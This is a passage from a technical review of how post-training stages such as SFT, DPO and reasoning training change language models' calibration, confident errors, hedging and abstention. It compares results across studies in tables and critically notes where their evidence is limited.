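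Nakkiran and colleagues avoided this problem by counting all wordings of an answer together. They tested the base Mistral-7B and two closely related checkpoints, one trained with SFT alone and one with SFT and DPO. The DPO model was significantly miscalibrated, while the base and SFT models were better calibrated. In the Mistral family, the clearest miscalibration therefore appeared after preference optimization, whereas in Tulu 3 the change had already begun by the end of SFT.

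### How much of the increase comes from the prompt

Chat models normally receive a question inside a chat template, a fixed layout that marks the user's words and the assistant's. Base models receive plain text. Huang and colleagues therefore also prompted three instruction-tuned models without the template, and again counted wrong answers given with 95% confidence or more.

| Model | Base | Instruction-tuned, with template | Instruction-tuned, bare prompt |
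|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 63 | 1,630 | 864 |
| Qwen3-8B | 92 | 924 | 378 |
| Llama 3 8B | 18 | 637 | 108 |

They conclude that the changed weights, not the template, explain most of the increase. Their counts support this narrowly for Mistral-7B, where removing the template eliminated 49% of the increase, but not for Qwen3-8B or Llama 3 8B, where it eliminated 66% and 85%. The bare prompt is also an imperfect control because it lacked the instruction to answer briefly and the two worked examples that were in the base models' prompt.

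Even so, all three models made at least four times as many confident errors as their base versions when they had no template. Post-training also teaches a model how to respond to a template, so an increase that appears only with the template is still a result of post-training, and it is the increase that chat users encounter.

Another reason for caution about the exact numbers is that the paper's tables are inconsistent. The Llama 3.1 8B base model has 38 confident errors in the main comparison, 23 in the breakdown by question set and 63 in the comparison of stages. The instruction-tuned Qwen3-8B has 1,768 in one table and 924 in another.

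The tables disagree on whether post-training made the models more accurate. In the main comparison, the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B falls from 55.3% to 45.6%. In the breakdown, it rises from 32.1% to 42.8% on PopQA and from 48.6% to 62.1% on TriviaQA. ECE depends on accuracy as well as confidence, so if accuracy did fall by ten points, part of the rise in ECE reflects lower accuracy rather than a change in confidence. Confident errors increase between the base and final models in every version of the figures, so the direction of the effect is much more certain than its size.

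### Whether post-training rescales confidence or destroys it

Counting the answers above a fixed confidence threshold doesn't show whether confidence has lost information or only changed scale. Suppose a model gives its answer a probability of 82% and the only alternative 18%. A temperature of 0.5 squares both numbers and rescales them to sum to 100%, which raises the 82% to 95%. Thousands of wrong answers could cross the threshold this way while right answers still ranked above them as often as before. A developer could correct a change of scale by adjusting the temperature, but that would not recover a ranking that training had destroyed.

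*Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026), a study mainly about stated scoring thresholds, tested this directly for preference optimization. Moon gave 500 multiple-choice questions from a corrected version of MMLU to the SFT and preference-optimized checkpoints of four open model families. Each question appeared four times with the options in different positions, so that a bias toward one letter would not distort the results. Moon measured overconfidence as the average probability of the chosen option minus the accuracy.

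It rose in all four families, by 0.093 on average (95% interval 0.084 to 0.101). Accuracy hardly changed (−0.005). Moon then found the temperature that best calibrated each checkpoint. A higher fitted temperature means the original probabilities were sharper.

| Model family | Rise in overconfidence | Fitted temperature, before → after | Change in ECE | Change in ECE once rescaled | Change in AUROC |
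|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.078 | 2.19 → 3.57 | +0.084 | −0.006 | −0.015 |
| Olmo 2 7B | 0.135 | 1.49 → 2.66 | +0.129 | −0.004 | −0.008 |
| Tulu 3 8B | 0.064 | 2.13 → 3.12 | +0.062 | +0.006 | −0.016 |
| SmolLM3 3B | 0.094 | 1.95 → 3.14 | +0.086 | −0.015 | +0.007 |

When given its own temperature, each preference-optimized model was about as well calibrated as the SFT model before it. The AUROC, which measures ranking, changed by less than 0.02 in every model family. Sharpening would produce both results, which indicate that little information was lost.

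One limit of the test is that three of the four families in effect share their preference data. Another is that the models, especially Tulu 3, sometimes put less than half of their probability on the four option letters, although the average rise was still 0.093 without those questions. Moon also did not include base models, so we can't tell from the result how SFT affected the ranking. The SFT checkpoints were already overconfident by 0.10 to 0.19. In the three families that ended with RLVR, that last stage added only another 0.01 to 0.03, which is modest beside the 37% rise in confident errors that Huang and colleagues found at the same step in Tulu 3.

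Huang and colleagues report a much larger loss for a different signal, semantic entropy. To measure it, a researcher samples several answers to one question, groups those with the same meaning, and calculates how widely the answers spread over the groups. Semantic entropy separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.78 in the base models, but 0.51 in the instruction-tuned models, which is hardly better than chance.

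Sharpening alone could cause much of that fall. If a model gives its answer to one question a probability of 99% and its answer to another 99.9%, ten samples will all agree about 90% of the time for the first question and 99% of the time for the second. The two answers will usually look equally certain from the samples alone, even though one still has a higher probability. The researchers also sampled at a temperature of 0.7, which sharpens the distribution further.

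Another of their tests supports this reading. They took 500 right and 500 wrong answers from each of two instruction-tuned models, all with at least 95% confidence. Agreement between samples gave AUROCs of 0.54 and 0.52, close to the reported 0.51, but the probability of the answer itself gave 0.66 and 0.72 on the same answers. Both figures would probably be higher over the full range of confidence, because choosing only very confident answers removes most of the variation that a ranking can use.

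For short answers, the evidence suggests that training rescales the confidence signal in token probabilities rather than destroying it, and this evidence is strongest for preference optimization. But Tian and colleagues found that Llama-70B's confidence ranked its answers less well after RLHF, which suggests that some training does lose part of the signal.

### Where confidence forms in the network

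Huang and colleagues also applied a technique called the logit lens to answers that ended with a confidence of 95% or more. A language model processes text through a stack of layers, 32 in Mistral-7B, and normally only the last one feeds the output. The logit lens applies the output step to an earlier layer to estimate which token would rank highest if the model stopped there. Through layer 26, the two leading tokens were almost tied. Over the next few layers, the gap between their logits, the raw scores behind the probabilities, grew to more than 4, which makes the leading token about 55 times as likely as the second.

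The late surge appeared for both right and wrong answers, and in the base model as well, so it does not show what post-training changed. On wrong answers, the instruction-tuned Mistral-7B settled on its final token at layer 28.4 on average, and the base model at layer 27.9. The researchers had selected only confident answers in every group, so similar paths to that confidence are not surprising. The one large difference they found between the two models was at layer 16, where the instruction-tuned model had much lower entropy. That fits poorly with their conclusion that overconfidence emerges only in the late layers.

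The correct token also ranked higher when the fact was better known. When the instruction-tuned Mistral-7B was confidently wrong, the correct first token had a median rank of 6 on TriviaQA and 42 on PopQA. The model often ranked the right answer to a common trivia question near the top, but it seems to have learned little about obscure facts.

To test whether the layers still held information about which answers were right, the researchers trained a simple classifier on the activations behind 2,000 right and 2,000 wrong answers, again all at 95% confidence or more. At layer 31, the classifier reached an AUROC of 0.81 in a model without additional DPO and 0.80 in one with ten additional epochs. Prolonged DPO therefore left this information almost intact, although extracting it required labelled examples.

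### A trial of bounded margins

DPO's loss always rewards a wider margin between the preferred and rejected replies. If that push causes overconfidence, a ceiling on the margin should reduce it. Huang and colleagues tested this by replacing βΔ in the loss with the smaller of βΔ and

M = 3.8 × exp(−H/ln V)

where H is the reference model's entropy at the first token and V is the number of tokens in its vocabulary. Once a pair reaches the ceiling, widening its margin further no longer lowers the loss. The ceiling is 3.8 when the reference model is certain and falls to 1.4 when it is completely uncertain. With β = 0.1, these values allow margins of 38 and 14.

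In this trial, the researchers trained the instruction-tuned Mistral-7B on the same 3,000 preference pairs with and without the ceiling. Only the loss differed, unlike in a comparison of published checkpoints.

| Epochs | Loss | Wrong answers at 95% or more | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Standard | 1,630 | 47.6% | 0.282 |
| 1 | Bounded | 1,591 | 47.6% | 0.279 |
| 8 | Standard | 2,409 | 43.8% | 0.391 |
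| 8 | Bounded | 1,559 | 47.6% | 0.332 |
| 10 | Standard | 2,137 | 42.9% | 0.410 |
| 10 | Bounded | 1,480 | 47.6% | 0.363 |

After eight epochs, the ceiling had prevented 35% of the confident errors and the loss of accuracy. But the starting model already made 1,615 such errors, and one epoch of standard DPO added only 15. The benefit appears mainly when developers train for longer than usual.

The ceiling only partly solved the problem. Between the first and tenth epochs, the bounded model's errors above the 95% mark declined, but its ECE rose from 0.279 to 0.363 while its accuracy stayed the same, so its confidence must have become less accurate overall. The ceiling made almost no difference in Qwen3-8B, where standard DPO had not inflated confidence.

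Lowering β, which sets how strongly DPO holds the model to its reference, increased confident errors. After one epoch of standard DPO, the model made 1,595 confident errors at β = 0.2, 1,630 at 0.1 and 1,701 at 0.05. This fits the theory that a smaller β allows more sharpening, but the effect is small compared with the jump from 258 to 621 errors at the DPO stage of Tulu 3. That jump may be due more to Tulu 3's preference data, or the amount of it, than to the shape of the loss.

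### Confidence within reasoning traces

A reasoning model's confidence can change as it works towards an answer. Li, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Shifts Confidence*, trained three versions of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the same mixture of mathematics problems:

- The SFT version imitated a larger teacher model's solutions, after the researchers had discarded those with wrong final answers.
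- The RL version received a reward only for a correct final answer.
- The third version used on-policy distillation, in which the model writes its own solutions and learns to match the teacher's probabilities at each token.

All three checkpoints started from the same model, so differences between them come from the training method, not the starting point or the problems. The study scored confidence by how concentrated the next-token probabilities were. It first tested whether this score, taken before the model wrote anything, predicted which problems the model would solve. It then sampled many solutions per problem and compared a majority vote over all of them with a vote over the most confident 10%. The figures are averages over four mathematics benchmarks.

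| Version | AUROC before reasoning | Accuracy, all solutions vote | Accuracy, most confident 10% vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.59 | 46.2% | 46.4% |
| SFT | 0.53 | 59.8% | 54.4% |
| RL | 0.32 | 57.4% | 62.8% |
| On-policy distillation | 0.64 | 58.5% | 53.5% |

Before reasoning, the RL model tended to be more confident about problems it later got wrong. Its AUROC of 0.32 still carries information, since reversing the order would give 0.68, but taking the confidence at face value would be misleading. After reasoning, the same model's confidence was the most useful of the four for choosing between solutions.

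The RL model began right and wrong solutions to AIME 2024 competition problems with almost the same confidence, and a gap appeared once it had committed to an approach. The SFT model was more confident in right solutions through most of the trace, so low-confidence solutions could be stopped early. When Li and colleagues did this, cutting the number of tokens to 30%, the SFT model's accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 18.8% to 26.9%. The distilled model was also more confident in right solutions at first, but this reversed partway through the trace.

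These results come from one 7-billion-parameter model tested only on mathematics, and the two AIME benchmarks have only 30 problems each. Voting with a tenth of the solutions also loses some of the benefit of a large vote, so the lower scores for SFT and distillation do not prove that their confidence was useless. The experiments do show that a single calibration figure for a reasoning model can hide opposite results at different points in its reasoning.

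Moon found a less encouraging result for reasoning models on trivia. On the same 100 questions, token probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.89 for the Olmo 3 base model's short answers, but 0.45 (interval 0.33 to 0.59) for Olmo 3 Think's final answers. A likely reason is that once the reasoning has settled on an answer, the model repeats it with near certainty whether or not it is right. This cannot fully explain the drop, because the AUROC was also low when Moon scored entire transcripts from Olmo 3 RL-Zero, which was trained with reinforcement learning directly from the base model and does not mark off its final answer. It was 0.55 on 200 questions, compared with 0.89 for the base model's answers.

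## Checkpoint comparisons of hedging and abstention

Because training can change a model's words and its token probabilities in different ways, researchers have also compared checkpoints by how often they hedge, what confidence they state when asked, and how often they decline to answer. In one early model family, RLHF shifted the wording from hedges towards expressions of certainty. In several newer families, preference optimization made models abstain more often but also made their token probabilities more overconfident.

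### Hedging before and after RLHF

The first direct evidence came from Zhou and colleagues, who compared three of OpenAI's GPT-3 models. The base model (davinci) and the model they class as supervised fine-tuned (text-davinci-002) produced more weakeners than strengtheners. The RLHF model (text-davinci-003) did the opposite. They found the same reversal between the base and chat versions of Llama 2, but the chat versions had gone through both SFT and RLHF, so only the GPT-3 comparison separates the two stages.

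The researchers combined 284 multiple-choice questions from MMLU with 49 prompts. Forty of the prompts asked the model to express its certainty, for example by including a hedge or a strengthener. Eight asked only for step-by-step reasoning, and one added no instruction. To count the markers, the researchers read through replies, listed the phrases they found and wrote text-matching patterns for them. They checked random samples of 100 by hand and repeated the process six times, until the patterns were more than 90% accurate. The final list had 76 strengtheners and 105 weakeners.

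Most of the prompts asked for a marker, so the reversal concerns which kind a model chooses on request and doesn't show that RLHF made spontaneous hedging rarer. In the nine deployed models that Zhou and colleagues tested in the same way, only 5% of replies to the plain prompt contained a marker of either kind, compared with 16% when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning and 65% when it asked for an expression of certainty. Replies with strengtheners were right more often than replies with weakeners (53% versus 32%, where random guessing would give 25%).

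The stage comparison rests on one model per stage, all from 2023 or earlier. The GPT-3 models were closed, so outsiders could not confirm that they differed only in the named stage. Zhou and colleagues attribute the reversal to raters' dislike of hedged replies, but whatever the cause, it was not uniform across the nine deployed models. Claude 2 was fairly balanced, and Llama 2 7B and Claude Instant used more weakeners than strengtheners.

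### Early models that avoided questions

*Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, a 2024 study in *Nature*, compared several model families across sizes and degrees of post-training. The early models often avoided questions. Larger models with more post-training more often gave plausible but wrong answers instead, including to difficult questions where human checkers frequently missed the mistake. The study supports the view that post-training replaces avoidance with wrong answers, but it does not show which stage is responsible because it groups fine-tuning and human feedback together.

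A model that has not yet learned to answer questions may also fail to answer for reasons other than doubt. Moon found a clear case in SmolLM3. When the models were told to abstain if they were less than 50% likely to be right, the automatic grader counted 72% of the midtraining checkpoint's replies as abstentions, but only 10% of the SFT checkpoint's. SFT had mostly taught the model to reply in the expected format. Nearly all of the midtraining checkpoint's replies had hit the length limit, many before giving an answer.

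### Abstention on questions that have no answer

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) is a larger test of abstention by training stage. It combines 20 datasets with more than 35,000 prompts and covers six reasons why a model should not simply answer. Some questions have no known answer, such as which country will host the 2050 Olympics. Others rest on a false premise, depend on personal opinion, concern events after the model's training, or are too vague to interpret. The rest leave out necessary information, such as the dog's weight in a question about how much of a drug to give a dog. The researchers created such gaps in three sets of mathematics and science problems by deleting everything before the final question.

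Their definition of abstention includes declining to answer, expressing uncertainty, adding a caveat, asking for clarification and correcting a false premise. Another language model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, classified each reply as abstaining or not, and its labels matched human labels 88% of the time. The main measure is recall, the share of questions calling for abstention on which the tested model abstained.

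Kirichenko and colleagues tested Tulu 3 at two sizes after each training stage. The accuracy figures in the table cover only the questions that have answers.

| Checkpoint | Recall, 8B | Accuracy, 8B | Recall, 70B | Accuracy, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 44% | 42% | 49% | 50% |
| After SFT | 43% | 65% | 57% | 70% |
| After DPO | 53% | 74% | 67% | 79% |
| After RLVR | 51% | 75% | 66% | 79% |

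DPO raised recall by ten points at both model sizes. At the same step in the 8B model, Huang and colleagues counted more than twice as many confident wrong answers. Preference optimization therefore made the model's token probabilities more extreme but also made it better at objecting to questions it should not answer. These effects are compatible because a model can learn that people like having false premises pointed out and still be just as certain about an obscure politician's birthplace.

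Kirichenko and colleagues emphasize that RLVR reduced abstention, and they suggest that rewarding clear-cut correct answers leaves models worse at handling uncertain questions. A drop fits the theory that right-or-wrong rewards discourage abstention. But it averaged only two points in the 8B model and one point in the 70B model, and the averages have no error margins. A judge that is wrong about 12% of the time could easily produce a drop that small if its mistakes varied with the style of the replies.

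SFT had a clearer negative effect on questions whose context lacked a necessary detail. Recall on these questions dropped sharply after SFT and was still lower in the fully trained model than in the base model. The researchers suspect that the training data contained few such questions. This would fit the cross-entropy account of SFT, in which a model learns to abstain only in the kinds of cases where its training examples demonstrate it.

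Part of the rise in recall may also come from practice on similar questions. Tulu 3's post-training data included the training portion of CoCoNot, a collection of requests that a model should not fulfil as stated, and AbstentionBench includes several test sets from the same collection. Another problem is that the judge's prompt included the label showing whether abstention was appropriate, which could have made the judge less likely to flag needless abstentions. The paper's finding that models rarely abstain without reason is therefore less secure than its comparison of checkpoints.

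Two post-training recipes applied to the same base model can differ more than two successive stages of one recipe. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which went through several rounds of SFT and DPO, had a recall of 66%, compared with 51% for the final Tulu 3 8B. At 70B, the two recipes scored 64% and 66%. A developer who knows only that a model has had SFT and DPO can therefore predict little about how often it will abstain.

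The models can also abstain correctly more often than their default rates suggest. When Kirichenko and colleagues added a system prompt describing the situations that call for abstention, recall rose in both ordinary and reasoning models, with little loss of precision. They doubt that the prompt fixes an underlying weakness in reasoning about uncertainty.

### Abstention and stated confidence on ordinary factual questions

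Most factual questions do have an answer, but the model may not know it. Moon tested this case with 1,000 short questions from TriviaQA and PopQA, using the same four model families as in the multiple-choice test of overconfidence. The prompt told the model to abstain if its answer was less than 75% likely to be correct. The table shows how often the grader counted a reply as an abstention. It also shows how often the model gave a probability of 90% or more when it was made to answer and then asked how likely its answer was to be right.

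| Model family | Abstentions: SFT → preference → final | Stated confidence of 90% or more: SFT → preference → final |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | 48% → 70% → 70% | 98% → 97% → 93% |
| Olmo 2 7B | 3% → 3% → 5% | 100% → 97% → 84% |
| Tulu 3 8B | 5% → 6% → 5% | 99% → 98% → 99% |
| SmolLM3 3B | 7% → 12% → 10% | 45% → 20% → 64% |

When forced to answer, the checkpoints were right on 35–61% of the questions, so a stated confidence of 90% or more was usually far too high. But in three of the four families, almost every answer after SFT already came with confidence that high. Preference optimization slightly lowered the share of these answers in those families and more than halved it in SmolLM3. The tendency to state very high percentages must therefore have come from SFT or an earlier stage in these models, even though their token probabilities became much more overconfident during preference optimization.

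Abstention did not fall in any family at the preference stage, and in Olmo 3 it rose by 22 percentage points. Average scores also improved under the stated rule, which deducted three points for each wrong answer. Olmo 3's score rose from −0.79 after SFT to −0.28 after preference optimization, and the other three families improved by 0.12 to 0.16. All scores were still below zero, the score a model would have received for abstaining on every question.

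The low abstention rates outside Olmo 3 call for some caution, because very few of the replies counted as abstentions opened with anything like "I don't know". The grader counted them because they never committed to an answer. Moon also used a stricter rule, which required a phrase such as "not sure" in the first sentence. Under that rule, Olmo 3's abstention rate rose from 36% to 73% during preference optimization, then fell to 62% after the final stage, which used RLVR. The rise during preference optimization appears with both methods, but the effect of the final stage depends on the method.

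A small change in the prompt could reverse the effect of preference optimization on abstention. On 500 of the questions, Moon added a line telling the model to reply with only its answer or with "I abstain". Tulu 3 then abstained 92% of the time after SFT, 70% after preference optimization and 76% after the final stage. Without that line, the same three checkpoints had abstained about 5% of the time, and preference optimization had raised the rate by one percentage point instead of lowering it by 22. The added line changed the abstention rate much more than any training stage did.

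Such results make it hard to give a checkpoint a single abstention rate. Tulu 3's preference stage increased abstention on questions without answers, left it almost unchanged on ordinary trivia, and reduced it when the prompt offered an explicit way to abstain. A fall in abstention from 92% to 70% isn't necessarily harmful, since the SFT model was declining many questions it could have answered.

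### Reasoning models abstain less often

The largest drops in AbstentionBench appeared in reasoning models. Kirichenko and colleagues compared two of them with the instruction-tuned models they were built from. Abstention recall fell from 66% for Llama 3.3 70B Instruct to 46% for DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B, and from 71% for Qwen2.5 32B Instruct to 43% for s1.1 32B, an average loss of 24 percentage points. It also fell on mathematics and science problems, where these models had become more accurate. When a problem lacked a necessary quantity, the models often made one up and used it to solve the problem.

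The paper discusses this loss alongside the small decline after RLVR, but the two reasoning models learned through SFT on reasoning traces from stronger models. The comparison therefore shows the effect of imitating reasoning that leads to definite answers, and is not direct evidence about reinforcement learning. The test procedure may also have contributed, because the researchers inserted a cue for a final answer after the reasoning, which might discourage a reply such as "the question doesn't give enough information".

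Not all reasoning models have low recall, either. OpenAI's o1 reached 66%, about the same as Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, although there is no version of o1 without reasoning training to compare it with. Raising s1.1's reasoning limit from 512 to 4,096 tokens improved its accuracy, but its abstention stayed flat on one set of word problems and fell on another. Changing o1's reasoning effort had no consistent effect.

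Moon found a similar gap within the Olmo 3 family. On the same 100 trivia questions, when told to abstain below 75% confidence, Olmo 3 Instruct abstained on 69% and Olmo 3 Think on 35%. About half of the Think model's abstentions were replies that ran out of tokens before reaching an answer, so it deliberately abstained even less often.

Kirichenko and colleagues found more expressions of uncertainty when they let the judge read the models' reasoning as well as the final reply, but the models often gave a definite answer in the reply anyway. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise concludes that reasoning models can internally recognize whether a problem is solvable but fail to abstain when it isn't.

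### Reasoning models state more accurate confidence

Evidence that seems to point the other way comes from Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*. They asked each model to solve a question, reflect on its confidence and then choose one of ten levels, from "almost no chance" to "almost certain". Reasoning models did better than their ordinary counterparts on every calibration measure in 33 of 36 combinations of model and dataset. The exact count is uncertain, because two of the six reasoning models have identical figures throughout the main tables, which suggests a copying error. The other models show the same pattern, as in these three pairs on TriviaQA:

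| Ordinary model → reasoning model | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B Instruct → R1-Distill-Qwen | 71.8% → 72.7% | 0.129 → 0.042 | 0.77 → 0.78 |
| GLM-4 → GLM-Z1 | 81.4% → 82.4% | 0.084 → 0.029 | 0.68 → 0.78 |
| EXAONE 3.5 → EXAONE Deep | 71.5% → 68.7% | 0.130 → 0.104 | 0.75 → 0.76 |

Accuracy barely changed in the first two pairs and fell in the third, so higher accuracy cannot explain the better calibration. Qwen2.5 Instruct placed more than 80% of its answers in the two highest confidence levels. R1-Distill-Qwen used a wider range but rarely went below 55%. On a harder set of questions, it answered 49% correctly and had an ECE of 0.195.

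The improvement seems to come more from the act of reasoning than from a lasting change in the model's self-knowledge. Yoon and colleagues removed the passages of R1-Distill-Qwen's reasoning where it explored alternatives or backtracked, then asked for its confidence again. Its ECE rose from 0.042 to 0.161. Removing only the reflection on confidence raised it to 0.063. Ordinary models improved without extra training when the prompt included three examples of such reasoning. GLM-4's ECE fell from 0.150 to 0.029, and Qwen2.5's from 0.135 to 0.091.

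The two studies of reasoning models measure different behaviours. Yoon and colleagues used questions that have answers and explicitly asked for a confidence level, while Kirichenko and colleagues mostly measured whether a model would object to a defective question without being asked for its confidence. For the dog whose weight is missing, a reasoning model might assume 10 kilograms, recommend 50 milligrams and, if asked, give its confidence as 60%. That might be a fair estimate, but AbstentionBench would still count the unqualified recommendation as a failure, and a user who didn't ask for a confidence level would never see one. Reasoning training can therefore improve the confidence estimates a model gives when asked while making it less likely to point out a defective question on its own.

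### Stated confidence compared with internal confidence

Tian and colleagues found that in RLHF models such as ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Claude, stated confidence was usually better calibrated than token probabilities, often with about half the ECE. This complicates any claim that RLHF suppresses uncertainty in every form, but it does not show that RLHF improved stated confidence, because the comparison is between two signals from the same trained model. RLHF generally made token probabilities less calibrated, so stated confidence could be the better calibrated of the two even if RLHF had not changed it. The finding also does not extend to all models, since Moon's small models stated a near-constant confidence of 90% or more.

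A number given on request is still different from the wording of an ordinary reply. Liu, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *MetaFaith*, measured how closely a model's wording matches its internal confidence. Their method splits a reply into separate assertions, and a judge model rates how decisively each one is worded, from 0 to 1. Internal confidence comes from sampling 20 more replies to the same question and checking what share of them support the assertion. The score for a reply is

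faithfulness = 1 − average of |decisiveness − internal confidence|

Suppose a model replies "It's Nouakchott" with a decisiveness of 1, and 12 of the 20 further replies agree. The model's internal confidence is then 0.6, which is 0.4 below the reply's decisiveness, so the reply's faithfulness is 1 − 0.4 = 0.6. A hedged reply with a decisiveness of 0.6 would have a faithfulness of 1. The judge's decisiveness ratings only roughly match human ratings, with a correlation of about 0.67 on short answers.

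Under the default prompt, Tulu 3 8B's faithfulness score, which measures how well its wording matches its internal confidence, was about 0.40 after SFT and about the same after DPO, so preference optimization did not noticeably worsen the match. The wording may still have changed, because the score penalizes both too much and too little hedging and also depends on internal confidence. Sharpening the output distribution makes sampled replies agree more often, which raises internal confidence and brings it closer to the level a plain statement conveys. A model could therefore maintain or improve its score by becoming more certain of its wrong answers.

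### Changes at each stage

The table lists the changes by stage, in percentage points. For abstention and recall, "up" means a model warned readers more often.

| Stage | Measure | Change | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | Weakeners against strengtheners on request, GPT-3 | Weakeners still more common, as in the base model | Zhou and colleagues |
| SFT | Recall on questions calling for abstention, Tulu 3 | Down 1 at 8B, up 8 at 70B; sharply down where context is missing | Kirichenko and colleagues |
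| Preference optimization | Weakeners against strengtheners on request, GPT-3 | Reversed: strengtheners more common | Zhou and colleagues |
| Preference optimization | Recall on questions calling for abstention, Tulu 3 | Up 10 at both sizes | Kirichenko and colleagues |
| Preference optimization | Abstention on trivia under a 75% rule, four families | Up 22 in Olmo 3, up 0 to 5 in the others | Moon |
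| Preference optimization | The same with "I abstain" offered, Tulu 3 | Down 22 | Moon |
| Preference optimization | Answers with a stated confidence of 90% or more, four families | Down 25 in SmolLM3, down 1 to 3 in the others | Moon |
| Preference optimization | Match between wording and internal confidence, Tulu 3 8B | About the same | Liu and colleagues |
| RLVR | Recall on questions calling for abstention, Tulu 3 | Down 2 at 8B, down 1 at 70B | Kirichenko and colleagues |
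| RLVR | Abstention on trivia under a 75% rule, Olmo 2, Olmo 3 and Tulu 3 | Between down 1 and up 2 | Moon |
| SFT on reasoning traces | Recall on questions calling for abstention, two models | Down 20 and down 28 | Kirichenko and colleagues |
| Reasoning training of several kinds | Calibration error of stated confidence on TriviaQA, three pairs | Lower in all three | Yoon and colleagues |

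## What human raters and reward models prefer

According to Zhou and colleagues, the GPT-3 family shifted from hedges to expressions of certainty because raters dislike uncertain language. For this explanation to hold, raters must mark down hedged replies, reward models must learn to do the same, and training on those rewards must change how the language model answers. Researchers have found a small penalty on hedging in the rating data and a much larger one in reward models. The effect on trained models seems to depend on whether the training prompts ask for a confidence level.

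### A small penalty in the preference data

Zhou and colleagues searched four public preference datasets for the weakeners and strengtheners on their lists. Two came from OpenAI, one came from Anthropic, and the fourth consisted of synthetic comparisons. Weakeners appeared in 5.02% of the rejected texts and 4.47% of the chosen ones. Strengtheners also appeared slightly more often in rejected texts (2.95%) than in chosen ones (2.72%).

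In these data, raters mildly penalized hedging, but they also preferred plain text to strengtheners. If the datasets contain equal numbers of chosen and rejected texts, as paired data do, about 47% of the texts with a weakener were chosen. In direct comparisons, raters preferred weakeners 9% less often than plain text and 8% less often than strengtheners.

These counts can't show that the hedge caused the rejection. People and models tend to hedge when they know less, so hedged texts may contain worse answers. The expressions the researchers collected also include "I don't know", and a text with that phrase may contain no answer.

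### Hedging and what comes with it

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had crowdworkers mark ten kinds of error in 900 texts, most of them written by language models, and had other crowdworkers rate the overall quality of the same texts from 1 to 5. Refusals lowered the quality ratings the most, while factual errors had a much smaller effect. Raters can spot a refusal immediately but have to check facts. The tasks were news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, so a refusal usually meant turning down a reasonable request rather than admitting ignorance of a fact.

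In a second experiment, the models had hidden instructions to sound either authoritative or "cautious, defensive and uncertain". Perceived assertiveness and quality had a correlation of 0.68. But the cautious instruction also raised the refusal rate from 3.5% to 24% and shortened replies, so raters might have been reacting to unhelpfulness instead of tone.

The researchers therefore set the refusals aside and checked 300 examples of each error type themselves. They found fewer factual errors in the cautious replies than in the ordinary ones, probably because shorter replies make fewer claims. The crowdworkers, however, reported more errors in the cautious replies, and they missed more errors in the assertive ones. This is fairly good evidence that tone affects how accurate a reply seems, although the researchers knew what they were looking for when they checked.

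Raters who can see the right answer seem to ignore hedges. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) reports a test in which GPT-4o added expressions of certainty or uncertainty to existing answers, and people checked that the results read naturally. Nine raters then judged whether answers were correct, with a reference answer beside each one. Their accuracy was 87.3% for both plain answers and those with added certainty, and 87.0% for those with added uncertainty. Each group saw only 100 answers, and judging correctness is not the same as choosing a preferred reply. Still, the two studies together suggest that raters rely on tone instead of checking, which would matter most when they have no reference answer.

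*Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* found that when researchers added hedges to all the wrong replies and only the wrong replies, people accepted 34% of them instead of 59%, and their estimates of correctness fell by 17 points. In another condition, the system hedged according to its own uncertainty, and 69% of its hedges fell on errors. People accepted 49% of the correct replies that it hedged, compared with 87% without the hedge, but the differences in this condition were not statistically significant.

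When a hedge leads a user to reject a wrong answer, the user benefits. But if the same person rates replies for a preference dataset, they may give the hedged reply a low score, and training would then discourage a useful warning.

### Language models as raters

Language models also serve as raters, and they can penalize hedges even when people do not. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* tested five models as judges in two ways. In the first test, the judge used a reference answer to decide whether a single reply was correct. In the second, it had no reference and chose the correct reply from a pair. The table shows how often the judges recognized the correct reply before and after the researchers added a hedge to it. The figures for single replies are for answers written by GPT-4.

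| Judge | Single reply, plain → hedged | Pair, both plain → correct reply hedged |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 95.0% → 47.8% | 77.0% → 46.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 82.6% → 77.4% | 77.3% → 58.0% |
| Llama 3 70B | 94.8% → 91.8% | 88.5% → 72.0% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 86.5% → 88.5% | 92.9% → 86.3% |
| GPT-4o | 92.7% → 73.7% | 93.3% → 88.3% |

Strengtheners usually count against a reply too, but less than weakeners do. In a further test, Llama 3 70B compared replies from GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo. GPT-4o won 58.6% of the comparisons when neither model hedged, but only 22.8% after the researchers added weakeners to GPT-4o's replies.

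Some of the judges' errors may be understandable, because one of the inserted phrases was "I cannot provide a definitive answer, but", which a judge might reasonably treat as declining to answer. All five judges date from 2024 or earlier, and the stronger ones were less affected when comparing pairs, so the results may not hold for current judges. But preference data labeled by judges like these would probably penalize hedging much more than the four public datasets do.

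### How a small gap in the data could become a large gap in scores

Zhou and colleagues also tested an open-source reward model from OpenAssistant, built on the DeBERTa language model and trained on the same four datasets. They paired questions such as "What is the capital of Mauritania?" with 30 common openings such as "I think it's". Plain openings scored 4.03 on average, expressions of certainty 0.82 and expressions of uncertainty −1.86. Users rely about equally on plain statements and on those that express certainty, so how certain a reply sounds doesn't fully explain the reward model's large preference for plain statements.

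The gap between plain openings and weakeners is 5.88 points, which is far larger than the preference data would imply. Reward models usually learn scores for which

probability that raters prefer A to B = σ(score of A − score of B)

If the 9% difference in the datasets means that raters choose plain text in 54.5% of comparisons and hedged text in 45.5%, the matching score gap is ln(0.545/0.455), or 0.18. A gap of 5.88 would mean that raters choose plain text 99.7% of the time.

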